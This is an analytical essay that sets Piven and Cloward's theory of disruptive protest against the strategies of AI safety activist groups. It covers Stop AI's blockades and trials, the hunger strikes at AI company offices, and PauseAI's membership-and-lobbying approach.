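# Piven and Cloward's theory of disruptive protest and the dispute over AI safety activism

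## What Piven and Cloward argued, and what their critics replied

In *Poor People's Movements* (1977), the American social scientists Frances Fox Piven and Richard A. Cloward asked how poor people in the United States have won concessions from government. They concluded that people without money or connections gain most by disrupting the institutions around them, and that organizers tend to waste a moment of unrest when they spend it building a lasting membership group. Campaigners who want governments to limit or halt the development of advanced AI face a version of that choice. Members of Stop AI break the law to obstruct AI companies, PauseAI recruits a law-abiding mass membership, and other advocates lobby officials. Neither Stop AI nor PauseAI appears to cite the book, so applying it to their dispute means extending a theory based on strikers, the jobless and welfare mothers.

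### From hardship to concession

Piven and Cloward set out to explain why rebellion is rare in history when sharp inequality is common. They thought that work, family and law usually keep people from rebelling, and that the American poor in particular learn to blame themselves for being poor. This changes, they argued, only when hardship suddenly worsens and the routines that regulate daily life, above all regular work, break down at the same time. People who lose their jobs are less likely to blame themselves when many of their neighbors have lost theirs too. Piven and Cloward saw both conditions in the 1930s, when unemployment reached a third of the workforce, and again after the Second World War, when changes in southern farming pushed millions of black Americans off the land, many of them into northern ghettos where unemployment was at depression levels.

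Discontent usually shows first in how people vote. Politicians who see their voters drifting away offer sympathetic words, which encourage people to go further if the hardship is bad enough. Mass defiance follows when large numbers of people stop regarding the rules as just, start claiming rights, come to believe they can change something, and break the rules together. Piven and Cloward deliberately left leaders, programs and constitutions out of their definition of protest. Rent defaults, truancy or a surge of welfare applications could count, as long as the people involved saw themselves as acting with others.

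In *Poor People's Movements*, Piven and Cloward argue that the form of people's defiance depends on their place in institutions, and that people cannot defy an institution to which they have no access and make no contribution. Factory workers know the foreman and the assembly line, so they strike. The unemployed have no work to stop, so they riot or crowd the relief office. Piven and Cloward thought students were right to protest the Vietnam War on campus, because the university was the one institution that depended on them. Critics had called those protests foolish, since universities were not waging the war.

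That rule leads to the book's definition of disruption as "the withdrawal of a crucial contribution on which others depend." Disruptive power is the leverage protesters gain from such a withdrawal. The amount of leverage depends on whether the contribution is crucial, whether the people harmed by its loss have anything to concede, and whether the protesters can protect themselves from reprisal. The poor do badly on all three. A slum landlord may have nothing to give his tenants, and some unemployed people contribute so little to any institution that the only thing they can withhold is orderly behavior.

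Piven and Cloward argued that the effect of even a successful disruption depends on electoral politics. In stable times a government can ignore disruption at the margins of society and use force when it affects central institutions, as American governments did when railroad workers struck in the late nineteenth century. During electoral instability, when voters' loyalties are shifting and leaders fear losing parts of their coalition, ignoring the disorder looks like failure, and repression may drive away other groups whose votes the leaders need. They wrote that even serious disruptions force concessions "only when the calculus of electoral instability favors the protestors." Readers who take the book as a general recommendation of disorder overlook this condition, which is central to the theory.

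Concessions then help to end the movement. Governments usually grant a new procedure along with a benefit, so strikers get a grievance system in place of the sit-down, and their leaders get seats on committees. A concession may also satisfy a movement's moral claim while giving its members very little. The Townsend Movement of the 1930s, which wanted a pension of $200 a month for the old, had gathered some 25 million signatures when Congress passed the Social Security Act. The Act gave pensions to future retirees and left out Townsend's supporters, but it took away the public's sympathy for them. Once sympathizers were satisfied, officials could safely arrest whoever was still protesting. Some gains disappear once protest subsides, as relief payments did. Others survive because powerful groups can accept them, and Piven and Cloward count union recognition and the black vote in the South among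 these.

### Why organizers fail

Most organizers on the left held that the poor could make up for their lack of money with numbers if someone gathered them into a formal organization, meaning a lasting body with members, staff, a budget and leaders. Such an organization needs a steady supply of rewards to keep its members, and organizers expected to extract those rewards from the authorities. In *Poor People's Movements*, Piven and Cloward call this expectation the model's grave flaw, because elites do not keep rewarding an opposition that is strong enough to hurt them.

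In Piven and Cloward's account, officials frightened by crowds during an upheaval turn to the new organizations for somebody to talk to, inviting their leaders to hearings and sometimes funding them. The leaders conclude that their organization has influence, but the officials are responding to the crowds, and they favor the organization because it takes people out of the street and into meetings. The leaders now need official goodwill to keep the organization going, so they have a reason to discourage the disorder that gained them access. When the unrest fades, most of these organizations collapse, and the rest survive by giving up their opposition. Piven and Cloward acknowledged a debt to Robert Michels, who had found the same drift toward caution in the German Social Democrats decades earlier.

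Piven and Cloward's main complaint is that organizers wasted opportunities. Moments of mass defiance are short and nobody can produce them at will, so an organizer controls little except how to use the weeks or months available. They thought collecting dues cards was the wrong way to use a strike wave.

### Four movements

The movement of the unemployed in the 1930s fits this account most closely. Crowds in relief offices won payments on the spot, and for a time twenty million people were on the relief rolls. Administrators then moved complaints out of the neighborhood offices. In Chicago they set up a central grievance office, and the top two leaders of one unemployed group there took jobs with the federal relief agency. The Workers' Alliance of America, a national body that grew out of the local groups, turned to lobbying. It drafted a $6 billion relief bill that lost overwhelmingly, and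 in 1937 Congress adjourned two days before the Alliance's marchers reached Washington. The Alliance's president, David Lasser, left in 1940 for a post in the federal work-relief program, and the organization dissolved a year later.

Herbert Benjamin, one of the Alliance's leaders, thought Piven and Cloward's history of it unfair, and they printed his letter in a footnote. He wrote that the Alliance had besieged congressmen in their offices, and that people credited it with helping to unseat the chairman of the House Rules Committee. It was easy to get the jobless to shout at a social worker, he argued, but the Alliance had taught them to target the people who set the budget. Piven and Cloward replied that the relief office was a political institution too, and that disrupting it was what moved the people who set the budget. Neither side could show what the other strategy would have won in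 the same years.

Contrary to the usual account, the book argues that factory workers got the most out of government in the early Depression, before they had unions, because their strikes threatened the whole economy at a time of electoral upheaval. In its account, union membership then grew largely because the federal government protected it, and labor's political influence declined. Piven and Cloward granted that the unions lasted and that they protect their members, but attributed this to the position of workers in mass production, which few other poor people share.

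The southern civil rights movement is their example of leaders who chose well. The Southern Christian Leadership Conference, Martin Luther King's organization, went from city to city setting up confrontations and left little local structure behind, which many activists held against it. Piven and Cloward agreed that the method was manipulative by conventional standards, but they argued that no network of local groups could have won the Civil Rights Act of 1964 or the Voting Rights Act of 1965. They thought those laws took a crisis that broke up the Democratic Party's southern base. The case also shows how much structure they were willing to accept, since they described the black church, an established institution, as the hub through which the movement mobilized.

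### The welfare rights movement

Piven and Cloward took part in the fourth case, and they told readers to judge for themselves how much their partisanship had biased the account. In 1965 they finished research showing that for every family receiving Aid to Families with Dependent Children, the main federal program for poor families, at least one more was eligible but received no aid. They proposed a drive to enroll these eligible families. *The Nation* published the plan in May 1966, and it later became known as the Cloward-Piven strategy.

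The plan aimed to get money to new welfare recipients at once and to win a national minimum income, and the electoral part of the theory explained how the first could lead to the second. The cost of the new benefits would fall on the large northern industrial states, which national Democrats needed to win and which received proportionately less federal reimbursement than states with low benefits. Mayors and governors would face a fiscal crisis and a quarrel among white workers, the white middle class and the black poor, all of them Democratic voters. These officials, who had more power than the poor, would lobby Washington in their place to take over the cost, and a Democratic administration might respond with a national minimum income.

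George Wiley, who was leaving the Congress of Racial Equality, took up the idea. In the spring of 1966 he, Piven, Cloward and a few friends from the civil rights movement held a series of meetings in New York, where they argued over how to carry it out. *Poor People's Movements* records the disagreements. Piven and Cloward wanted an "organization of organizers," a loose network of students, clergy, antipoverty workers and militant recipients who would spread information and encourage mass applications for welfare rather than recruit members. The organizers found this manipulative. They believed that poor people should run their own organization, and they objected that the plan amounted to creating a crisis and praying, since people who start a crisis do not control how the government responds. Piven and Cloward conceded that the risk was real, but added that families who got onto the rolls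 and then lost their benefits would be no worse off than before.

The organizers prevailed, partly because they had a practical way to hold a membership together. Existing recipients were entitled to special grants for clothing and furniture but rarely received them, and a noisy group at the welfare office could often get them, in some cases as much as $1,000 for a family. Wiley opened an office in Washington that May with about $15,000, some of it his own savings. On June 30 he led some 2,000 people to the Ohio statehouse at the end of a 155-mile march from Cleveland, while others demonstrated in cities across the country. The National Welfare Rights Organization held its founding convention in August 1967. According to *The Weight of Movements*, an interview with Piven (Gross 2020), it had more than 20,000 dues-paying members in 540 local groups by the end of the decade.

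Many families saw no reason to keep coming once they had received their grant, and several state legislatures abolished the grants. The local groups shrank and then vanished.

Meanwhile, the number of families receiving this aid had grown from about 745,000 in 1960 to 3 million in 1972, and its annual cost from less than $1 billion to $6 billion. Offices approved 55 percent of applicants in 1960 and 70 percent in 1968. Piven and Cloward read this as a mass movement that nobody led. The timing gives them some support, since applications had already risen by a third between 1960 and 1963, before the organization existed. The organization had roughly one member for every hundred families on the rolls, so it can hardly have been the main cause. But their own account gives a large role to the federal antipoverty program, which paid for social workers who taught people the rules and lawyers who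 got courts to strike down residence requirements and other barriers. These staff may have been responding to the riots, as Piven and Cloward believed, but they were salaried employees of funded agencies, so the growth in the rolls is not clear evidence that disruption achieves more than organization. Congress also never enacted the larger aim, a national minimum income for poor families.

### Disruption, violence and noise

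Piven later named the source of this leverage "interdependent power," meaning that the powerful also depend on those below them. She explained it to Minnite (2015), in *The Power of Disruption*, with the example of nannies and maids in cities like New York. Such workers are very much included, though on bad terms, even if people call them excluded. If they stay home, the lawyers and managers who employ them may not get to work. Politicians likewise depend on voters. Piven's *Challenging Authority* (2006) connects the two kinds of dependence. When people defy the rules and disrupt the institutions they live in, they push forward issues that party managers had kept quiet to hold a majority together. Leaders then offer reforms to stop their coalition from splitting.

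Disruption in this sense is different from violence. A peaceful rent strike, for example, can bankrupt a landlord. Piven and Cloward thought the poor sometimes turn to violence but mostly avoid it because the penalties are overwhelming. They also noted that protesters had suffered most of the violence in American protest movements.

Disruption is harder to distinguish from publicity, because a protest can look disruptive on the evening news even if the protesters withhold nothing. The political scientist Michael Lipsky had argued from a New York rent strike that protest works by catching the attention of sympathetic outsiders, who then put pressure on the authorities, and that it is therefore a weak and unstable resource. Piven and Cloward replied that the strike he studied had consisted mostly of speeches and press releases, with very little withholding of rent, and that publicity of this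 kind gets token responses. They judged a protest by what stops working because of it. Piven still held this view in 2020, when she told Gross that one has to ask of any group which institutions it has the capacity to disrupt.

### The critics

Early reviewers on the left mostly objected to the politics. Some said that disruptive protest had produced the backlash that Richard Nixon exploited, and others said that the movements had won too little. Eric Hobsbawm, in The New York Review of Books, found the book "remarkably interesting" but thought the poor also needed policies and organizations able to carry them out. In their introduction to the 1979 paperback, Piven and Cloward replied that nobody fights over serious interests without making enemies, and that critics who wanted larger gains had to show how anyone could have won them. They also rejected the charge that they adored spontaneity,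 saying that they opposed mass-membership bureaucracies, not coordinated action.

Timothy Massad's *Disruption, Organization, and Reform*, published in the magazine *Dissent* in 1980, made a more damaging critique by checking the book's claims about the 1930s against the order of events. Section 7a of the National Industrial Recovery Act, which gave workers the right to organize, passed in June 1933 after several years with very few strikes. The strikes came afterwards, and Massad thought the law had provoked them. Congress did not pass Senator Wagner's stronger labor bill in June 1934, in the middle of that year's great strikes, but approved essentially the same bill a year later, when strikes were no more frequent. He credited the change to the Democratic landslide in the 1934 elections, Roosevelt's break with business and a Supreme Court ruling that struck down the earlier law. The largest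 strike wave in the country's history came in 1946, with more than five times as many lost workdays as in the peak year of the Depression. Congress responded in 1947 with the Taft-Hartley Act, which restricted unions.

Piven and Cloward can account for Taft-Hartley, because they never claimed that disruption works in every electoral climate, and Republicans had just taken Congress. But unless an observer can identify a favorable climate before the concessions arrive, defenders of the theory can excuse any failure afterward by saying the climate was unfavorable. Section 7a is harder for Piven and Cloward to explain, because the concession came before the disruption.

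Massad's figures on relief also raise a problem for Piven and Cloward. Relief spending rose in cities across the country from late 1929, by an average of about 250 percent between 1929 and 1931, but most of the protests he could trace after the spring of 1930 took place in New York, Chicago and Detroit. In "Middletown," the Indiana city that the sociologists Robert and Helen Lynd studied, relief costs had risen by 600 percent by 1933 without any protest. Need alone might explain much of the increase. Piven and Cloward could still say that unrest in the big cities frightened officials elsewhere, but, as Massad pointed out, that claim is very hard to disprove.

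Massad also denied that disruption and organization are opposites. The Communist Party staged the huge unemployed demonstrations of March 6, 1930. Union leaders planned the sit-down strike against General Motors so that a small number of men could stop the company, and the civil rights campaign in Birmingham was just as elaborate. Massad thinks the outcome depends on how much support protesters have from third parties, and that maximum disruption can drive those allies away. Piven and Cloward also gave outside support a role, as protection against repression. They wrote that Roosevelt could not safely crush the strikers because groups he relied on sympathized with them. Massad makes outside support the main cause, and for the labor laws his sequence of dates fits the record better.

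In return, he conceded that national membership organizations of the unemployed and of welfare recipients were probably a mistake, because their members were too poor and moved on too quickly to sustain them. He thought looser local groups suited such people better, while industrial workers, who stay in one place and see each other every day, could make a permanent union worthwhile.

The sociologist William Gamson studied the question quantitatively in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), which followed 53 American groups that had challenged the established order between 1800 and 1945. Contrary to what Piven and Cloward argued, groups with a bureaucratic structure and central control succeeded more often than looser ones. But groups that used force or other disruptive means also did better than those that did not, which supports their view, and they cited Gamson on the point that violence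 can be a calculated act by people who expect to win. The study is a limited test of their main claim because Gamson sampled groups. He could compare tight organizations with loose ones, but his data could not include a wave of rent defaults or welfare applications with no group behind it. *Poor People's Movements* had already criticized scholars who equate movements with movement organizations, because that definition excludes such events. In *Theory and Society* in 1984, Gamson and Emilie Schmeidler argued that organization can encourage insurgency as well as dampen it, and Cloward and Piven published a rejoinder.

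By then the dispute had narrowed to what kind of organization helps. Piven and Cloward had accepted cadres, churches and coordinated campaigns from the start, and their critics had given up on national unions of the very poor. The theory still does not explain how people keep anything going between upheavals. Maya Adereth, who interviewed Piven alongside Gross, asked her how she conceived of long-term strategy without a hierarchical organization. Piven answered that lasting change comes from repeated mobilizations, each drawing on the experience of the last. She did not explain who preserves that experience in the quiet years. The writers Mark and Paul Engler later tried to fill this gap by combining her ideas with those of conventional organizers.

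## The case for disruption: Stop AI and civil disobedience

### How the theory reaches the AI debate

The Englers wrote for activists who had just watched Occupy Wall Street rise and fade. In Truthout's *Can Frances Fox Piven's Theory of Disruptive Power Create the Next Occupy?*, they placed Piven at one end of a spectrum and Saul Alinsky, the best-known teacher of American community organizing, at the other. Alinsky built neighborhood groups slowly, while Piven studied brief outbreaks of mass defiance. The Englers thought *Poor People's Movements* made the two approaches look more incompatible than they are, and cited Piven's own career as evidence. In the 1980s she and Cloward founded Human SERVE to register poor voters, and the group helped bring about the 1993 law that lets Americans register to vote at welfare offices and when they get a driver's license. In the Englers' view, some people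 in a movement can specialize in building lasting organizations and others in mass protest.

The Englers also found the book vague about what an activist should do. For practical advice they turned to "civil resistance," a school of nonviolent protest that grew out of the theorist Gene Sharp's work. Its practitioners try to recognize a favorable moment, stage a provocative act of disobedience and escalate once others join in. The Englers saw parallels between these methods and Piven's theory, though such parallels are weaker evidence of influence than a citation.

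Stop AI takes its strategy from civil resistance. Its public proposal relies on research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth and cites Just Stop Oil, a British climate group that blocked roads, as proof that blockades work. The proposal does not cite Piven. One of Stop AI's organizers, Wynd Kaufmyn, told Morgan that members of Extinction Rebellion were mentoring the group (*Inside the AI resistance*, 2026). Extinction Rebellion is the climate movement that occupied parts of central London for two weeks in April 2019. *Extinction Rebellion*, by Carvalho and Gardner, traces the movement's methods to Gandhi and Martin Luther King, and its strategy to Chenoweth's work with Maria Stephan. Stop AI's documented links are therefore to the climate groups and Chenoweth. Piven's ideas may have reached these groups through the Englers, but that is a guess based on resemblance.

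Another possible meeting point is the magazine Waging Nonviolence, which ran both the Englers' article and a 2025 article on AI safety. The AI safety article complained that the movement had no equivalent of Greta Thunberg, and advised that movements need funding, networks and media attention. That advice is closer to a view that Piven and Cloward argued against, that of scholars who thought protest depends on leaders and resources.

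No activist, critic or scholar in the AI debate appears to cite Piven and Cloward directly. Sterri and Skjelbred make the closest argument in *Automation and its Discontents* (2025), where they ask how anyone could build enough political force for a lasting ban on advanced AI research. Other philosophers had proposed waiting for an AI accident and using the public's alarm. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt this would work, because companies can describe a small accident as a fixable glitch and a large one may come too late. They would rather use the anger of workers who lose their jobs to AI. They argue that the losses must come quickly, because in a slow transition elites can calm people with small concessions, and each displaced worker may see the loss as a personal failure to learn new skills. Piven and Cloward made nearly the same point about how people blamed themselves during the Depression.

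Sterri and Skjelbred expect labor movements to coordinate the revolt across borders, whereas Piven and Cloward thought union leaders had mostly tried to limit strikes. Sterri and Skjelbred also suggest that campaigners might, in the short run, oppose measures that reduce the harm to workers, such as labor protections or a universal basic income, because "workers need to feel the pain." Piven and Cloward's 1966 welfare plan was also meant to create a crisis, but by getting poor families money they were owed. Sterri and Skjelbred call their own strategy ethically dubious and admit that mass unemployment could bring authoritarian government instead of a ban. They add that people who had helped to speed up automation could hardly lead workers against it, so the two jobs would have to go to separate groups, and that the plan might collapse if the public heard of it.

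### Stop AI's argument

Stop AI proposes acting before unemployment rises. It wants governments to permanently ban the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI more intelligent and economically productive than any one person across all domains. It also wants to disband companies that exist only to build general-purpose AI, track computer hardware the way governments track nuclear supplies, and ban AI-generated text, images, audio and video.

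Stop AI's proposed technical limits are stricter than they may look. The group wants governments to first destroy every model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, about what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. It would then lower the limit to 10¹² and phase out any model above it. Stop AI likens this lower limit to the power of Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. But Watson's rating of 80 trillion operations is per second, while the limit covers all of training, so Watson would have reached it in about an eightieth of a second. Taken literally, the rule would eliminate nearly every neural network in use, including the specialized tools that Stop AI says it wants to allow.

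Stop AI defends so broad a ban by arguing that no experiment could show that an AGI will never come to want something that leads to human extinction. It concludes that nobody should build one, even if it could help medicine or the climate. No technology could meet that standard of proof, so the argument depends on the stakes being high enough to justify it. To show that they are, Stop AI cites the AI companies' own admissions that there is a real chance of extinction.

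According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, the AI safety movement has historically relied on an "inside game" of briefings, policy drafting and contacts in government and the companies. Stop AI thinks this is too slow. It complains that companies release new systems "way faster" than officials can understand them, and that governments depend on the companies to report on themselves. It also argues that little is lost by acting early if AGI takes longer to arrive than the group expects, but that there may be no second chance if AGI arrives within a year or two and nobody has acted. Stop AI concludes that people must do "everything possible, short of violence."

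Stop AI also believes that the public already agrees with it. In 2023 polls by the AI Policy Institute, 72 percent of Americans wanted AI development to slow down and 63 percent thought regulators should actively try to prevent superintelligence. Stop AI calls the government "tyrannical" for not acting on these views. But the polls do not show how many people would change their vote over AI, let alone risk arrest.

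Stop AI's plan for winning relies on Chenoweth's research, which it cites as finding that peaceful movements nearly always succeed in overthrowing a tyrannical government if they engage 3.5 percent of the country's population. The group intends to reach that share in the United States, about 12 million people, through civil disobedience and ordinary protest. Extinction Rebellion built its strategy on the same figure. Carvalho and Gardner report that critics accused Extinction Rebellion of treating a historical pattern as a law of nature and of applying findings from undemocratic countries to democracies. The second objection may be why the word "tyrannical" matters to Stop AI's argument, but voters can still remove a government that ignores a poll.

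Stop AI's other precedent, Just Stop Oil, involved far fewer people. Stop AI credits the group with pressuring Britain into issuing no new oil and gas licenses in 2024, with the support of much less than 1 percent of the population. The timing fits this claim, but Piven and Cloward would have looked first at that July's election, which brought in a Labour government that had campaigned on ending new licenses.

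Stop AI gives two accounts of what a blockade is for. Most of the proposal treats it as publicity. Protesters tell people what the companies are building, and more people join until the movement is large enough. Elsewhere the group claims it could stop AGI "very easily" if a few people "repeatedly barricaded entrances at AI company offices and data centers." This second account depends on stopping work rather than persuading the public. That is closer to what Piven and Cloward meant by disruption, although people who block a door from outside are not withdrawing a contribution of their own.

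Supporters of direct action elsewhere in the movement have mostly relied on the first. In *Alistair's Shortform*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, Alistair quoted King on creating a crisis that a community has to confront. He argued that disruption wins publicity, provokes moral outrage and forces people to think about an idea they had ignored, which can eventually lead to a government moratorium. He thought this kind of protest was extremely neglected in AI. Piven and Cloward also admired King's campaigns, but because the campaigns caused a crisis in the Democratic coalition.

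Stop AI admits in its proposal that peaceful civil disobedience may fail but argues that it "is worth trying if we are all going to die."

### From PauseAI to the blockades

Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner met through PauseAI. Both wanted to use civil resistance, which PauseAI does not allow, and according to Morgan this led them to start Stop AI after Reichstadter came to San Francisco in 2024. Reichstadter had already used civil resistance for other causes. In 2022 he went on a two-week hunger strike over climate change outside the offices of the mayor of Miami-Dade County, and spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest the Supreme Court's decision on abortion.

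The organizers of a sit-in planned for October 21, 2024, at OpenAI's gate in San Francisco said they would return after each arrest until a court held them in custody. They would then plead necessity, the defense that someone broke the law in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. If a jury accepted it, they hoped to be free to keep blocking the entrance. They knew that climate activists had tried the same defense with mixed results.

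On February 22, 2025, members of Stop AI chained shut the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters, and police detained them. Police later arrested Reichstadter again outside the building. KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* reports that he had allegedly violated a judge's order to stay away.

Stop AI then made the prosecution part of its campaign. In November 2025 an investigator working for the defense walked on stage at a public event in San Francisco and served a subpoena on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Stop AI took credit and announced that for the first time a jury of ordinary people would hear about the threat of extinction from AI. The trial ended in 2026 with a 14-day jail sentence.

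By then Reichstadter had left during internal disputes in August 2025, and that autumn the members had elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, known as Yakko. Hall thought that people who become too frightened tend to shut down, and under him Stop AI began to talk about surveillance, autonomous weapons and lost jobs as well as extinction. Kaufmyn, who sits on its leadership council, described the group to Morgan as a revolt against billionaires and corporate power. The broader message could widen its appeal, since more people have reason to worry about their jobs than have a view on superintelligence.

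### Hunger strikes and the Anthropic protests

The best-known AI protest of 2025 was a hunger strike by Reichstadter, who had already left Stop AI. On September 1, he sat down outside the San Francisco headquarters of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, and called on its managers and employees to stop the race to general intelligence. He lived on vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days. A few days after he began, the filmmaker and former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi started a similar protest outside Google DeepMind in London. Several news outlets covered the protests, but neither company responded.

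Protest against AI spread in 2026. Students staged an occupation in Washington in August, and on November 19 more than 100 people gathered outside Anthropic as its shares began trading. In the afternoon some of them blocked the front doors. Pho (2026) reports in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* that police arrested four, including Reichstadter. A police lieutenant told Pho that the four would be released with a ticket and a court date. Members of Stop AI stood outside with signs, but it is less clear whether the group organized the event.

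The crowd included people with inside knowledge of the industry. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) names Jacob Coxon, who had publicly resigned as an Anthropic researcher in September, and David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, who gave a speech. Many protesters wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. That demand is much narrower than Stop AI's, so people who would never support destroying every GPT-4-level model could accept it.

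Another group blocked the entrance to the Nasdaq building in New York the same day, using the same tactic as the protesters in San Francisco, and police arrested at least four people. *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO* (Wilkins, 2026) identifies the organizers as Stop Funding Billionaires. The group feared that the IPO would expose ordinary workers' retirement savings to a collapse in AI shares. It also objected to Anthropic supplying domestic surveillance and military technology.

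Four days later Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that he wanted the company to stop work on recursive self-improvement, stop training AI and spend at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that he promised to stop if any one of eight conditions were met, and that he also demanded a warning that "AI might kill everyone." He was still fasting on December 2, which *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) counts as his tenth day. Nothing in this coverage connects his strike to Stop AI.

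Pho noticed that AI safety advocates describe the danger as urgent, but few are willing to take drastic measures. Stop AI's members would agree, and pointing out this mismatch may be their most effective reply to more cautious colleagues. It does not show that drastic measures would work, however. Someone who thinks a blockade will fail or harm the cause has a reason to avoid it, no matter how great the danger.

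### Does disruption invite violence?

Kirchner disliked Stop AI's softer message. In November 2025 he walked out of a planning meeting, then came back and asked for access to the group's money. When Hall refused, Kirchner hit him several times in the head. Hall recalled him saying, "the non-violence ship has sailed for me." Kirchner later apologized, but the group expelled him. He then disappeared and missed a court date.

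A member of Stop AI called the police to warn that Kirchner might be a danger to people at AI companies, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. According to *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, the company sent employees pictures of the suspect and told them to take off their badges when they left and avoid clothes with its logo. A senior member of its security team later said there was no sign of an active threat. Stop AI published an account of the events and reaffirmed its commitment to nonviolence. PauseAI condemned Kirchner's actions and said it had "no affiliation with him or his organization." Kirchner was still missing when Morgan wrote about him three months later.

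People who knew Kirchner described despair more than tactics. They said he had been under great stress and was consumed by the thought of AI harming his sister. Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, asked activists to stop saying that AGI might kill everyone by 2027. He was concerned about the forecast, which many people who have never joined a blockade also believe. Still, Kirchner complained that the group had become less radical, and an organization that asks recruits to risk prison because of an emergency may attract some who find any restraint hard to accept.

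The April 2026 attack on Altman's house is weaker evidence about Stop AI. *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate, and that about an hour later police arrested a 20-year-old Texan outside OpenAI's headquarters on suspicion of the attack. There is no public evidence that Stop AI, PauseAI or any other group planned it. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment." Stop AI had promised in its proposal to condemn anyone who turned violent.

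Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of a small, technical community warning of extinction before it had built a broad coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into politics. If so, the fault lies with everyone who raised the alarm, including experts who only wrote papers and briefed officials. A defender of civil disobedience could add that a peaceful blockade gives frightened people something to do. Two episodes cannot settle whether such protests draw people toward violence or keep them from it, and only Kirchner is known to have belonged to a group that used them.

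A more specific worry is that the reasons Stop AI gives in the proposal for staying peaceful are mainly practical. The group cites Chenoweth's finding that nonviolent campaigns succeed about twice as often as violent ones. It also tells members that criminal records will not matter "if we're all dead." A member who accepts the emergency but stops believing that peaceful protest works will find little else in the proposal to keep him from violence.

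Kaufmyn said that after Kirchner's disappearance the group tried to build a stronger internal culture, using Extinction Rebellion's methods of mutual care. The group wanted to prevent another breakdown, which is different from seeking official goodwill, the practice Piven and Cloward criticized. Its last public event of 2025 was a vigil at San Francisco City Hall, where members held lanterns and prayed for the protection of every human life, including the lives of AI company employees. One speaker called those lives "sacred," a reason for nonviolence that would still apply if the blockades failed.

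## The case for organization and lobbying

PauseAI wants a pause, meaning a halt to the development of the most advanced AI systems under an international treaty. Stop AI's founders left the group because it bars its members from breaking the law. PauseAI hopes to get a pause by building an organized constituency of voters whose shared concern is visible and lasting enough for politicians to count. This plan is based on a different idea of what holds politicians back than expert lobbying is, though people often group the two together, partly because PauseAI lobbies too. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* says that every volunteer can become an amateur lobbyist. A lobbyist mostly tries to change what a legislator believes about AI, whereas PauseAI's leaders think many legislators already believe enough and have no reason to act on it.

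### The legislator who agrees

Matilda da Rui and PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, give the fullest statement of this view in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a 2026 post that is also a fundraising appeal. They ask readers to imagine an expert from ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for a ban on superintelligence, briefing a member of the European Parliament. The briefing convinces her, but she does nothing, because acting would mean fighting an industry that her government is courting for investment, and she is not hearing about AI from her voters. In a second version, she gets the same briefing after six months of messages from constituents who seem likely to remember the issue at an election, which makes it politically possible for her to act.

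The story has some basis in fact. At a PauseAI conference in the European Parliament in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the Parliament, agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support. One such remark is thin evidence, since a politician who doesn't want to act can always say that the public isn't ready. Da Rui and Fournes do not report any legislator who changed position after the letters arrived. PauseAI's own publications are also inconsistent about the diagnosis. *Theory of Change* describes the core problem as politicians' lack of information and emotional insight, which is closer to a lobbyist's view.

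Da Rui and Fournes think a treaty needs a public mandate, agreement among elites, political will in several major powers, a ready-to-use technical framework, and the ability to exploit a sudden crisis. They leave elite opinion and technical drafting mostly to experts and policy groups, and PauseAI takes on the rest. Political will looks like the hardest part of that job. PauseAI has national groups in more than fifteen countries but no organized presence in Asia, and a treaty without China would not stop the race.

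### Change Agents and Rebels

Da Rui and Fournes explain PauseAI's place in the movement using a framework from the movement strategist Bill Moyer, who argued that a durable movement needs people in four roles and tends to stall when one is missing or crowds out the others. Citizens treat the concern as normal and legitimate, and da Rui and Fournes include in this group the scientists and communicators who help the public understand it. Reformers work inside institutions, drafting policy and briefing officials. Rebels force the issue onto the agenda through defiance. Change Agents organize citizens into groups and coalitions that can gradually win over a majority. PauseAI calls itself a Change Agent and puts ControlAI among the Reformers.

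Da Rui and Fournes expect most readers to take PauseAI for a Rebel because it holds protests. They answer that the protests signal how many people care and how seriously, and they want the protests to look "solution-oriented and mainstream-coded." Here they rely on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who held that movements get politicians' attention by displaying worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. On this view, it doesn't matter much if a supporter's letter is clumsy, because experts make the argument and the letter only has to show that a voter cares.

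Da Rui and Fournes say legislators look for people who took time out of busy lives to write, but PauseAI's Activoice software lets a supporter send a personalized email in under a minute. Legislators who learn how little effort these emails take will probably discount them.

PauseAI also keeps more distance from Rebels than Moyer's scheme might suggest. Da Rui and Fournes say all the roles need each other, but they identify the Rebels in AI activism with groups that build on general anti-AI sentiment. They also refuse to ally with anyone they expect to foster violence or use tactics that would undermine PauseAI's long-term aims.

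Da Rui and Fournes cite Tilly, as well as the Englers' *This Is an Uprising* (2016), but nothing by Piven and Cloward. They take from the Englers the phrase "moment of the whirlwind," which means a surge of mass participation after a triggering event. Piven may have influenced them indirectly, since the Englers had written about her ideas, but da Rui and Fournes treat the whirlwind as a reason to build an organization in advance.

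### A revocable license

PauseAI began in 2023 as a Discord server run by its founder, Joep Meindertsma. For a while, a leadership group of around twenty people set its direction, with different members attending each meeting. A small paid executive team has since replaced that group. The team reports to a board, and a council of senior volunteers advises it.

PauseAI's national chapters adopt a shared mission statement, public positions and code of conduct, but otherwise run their own work. They use the PauseAI name under a license that the global organization can revoke. It also plans to own the web domains and social media channels that chapters depend on, so that it could withdraw those too. Local groups refer important press requests to higher levels of the organization.

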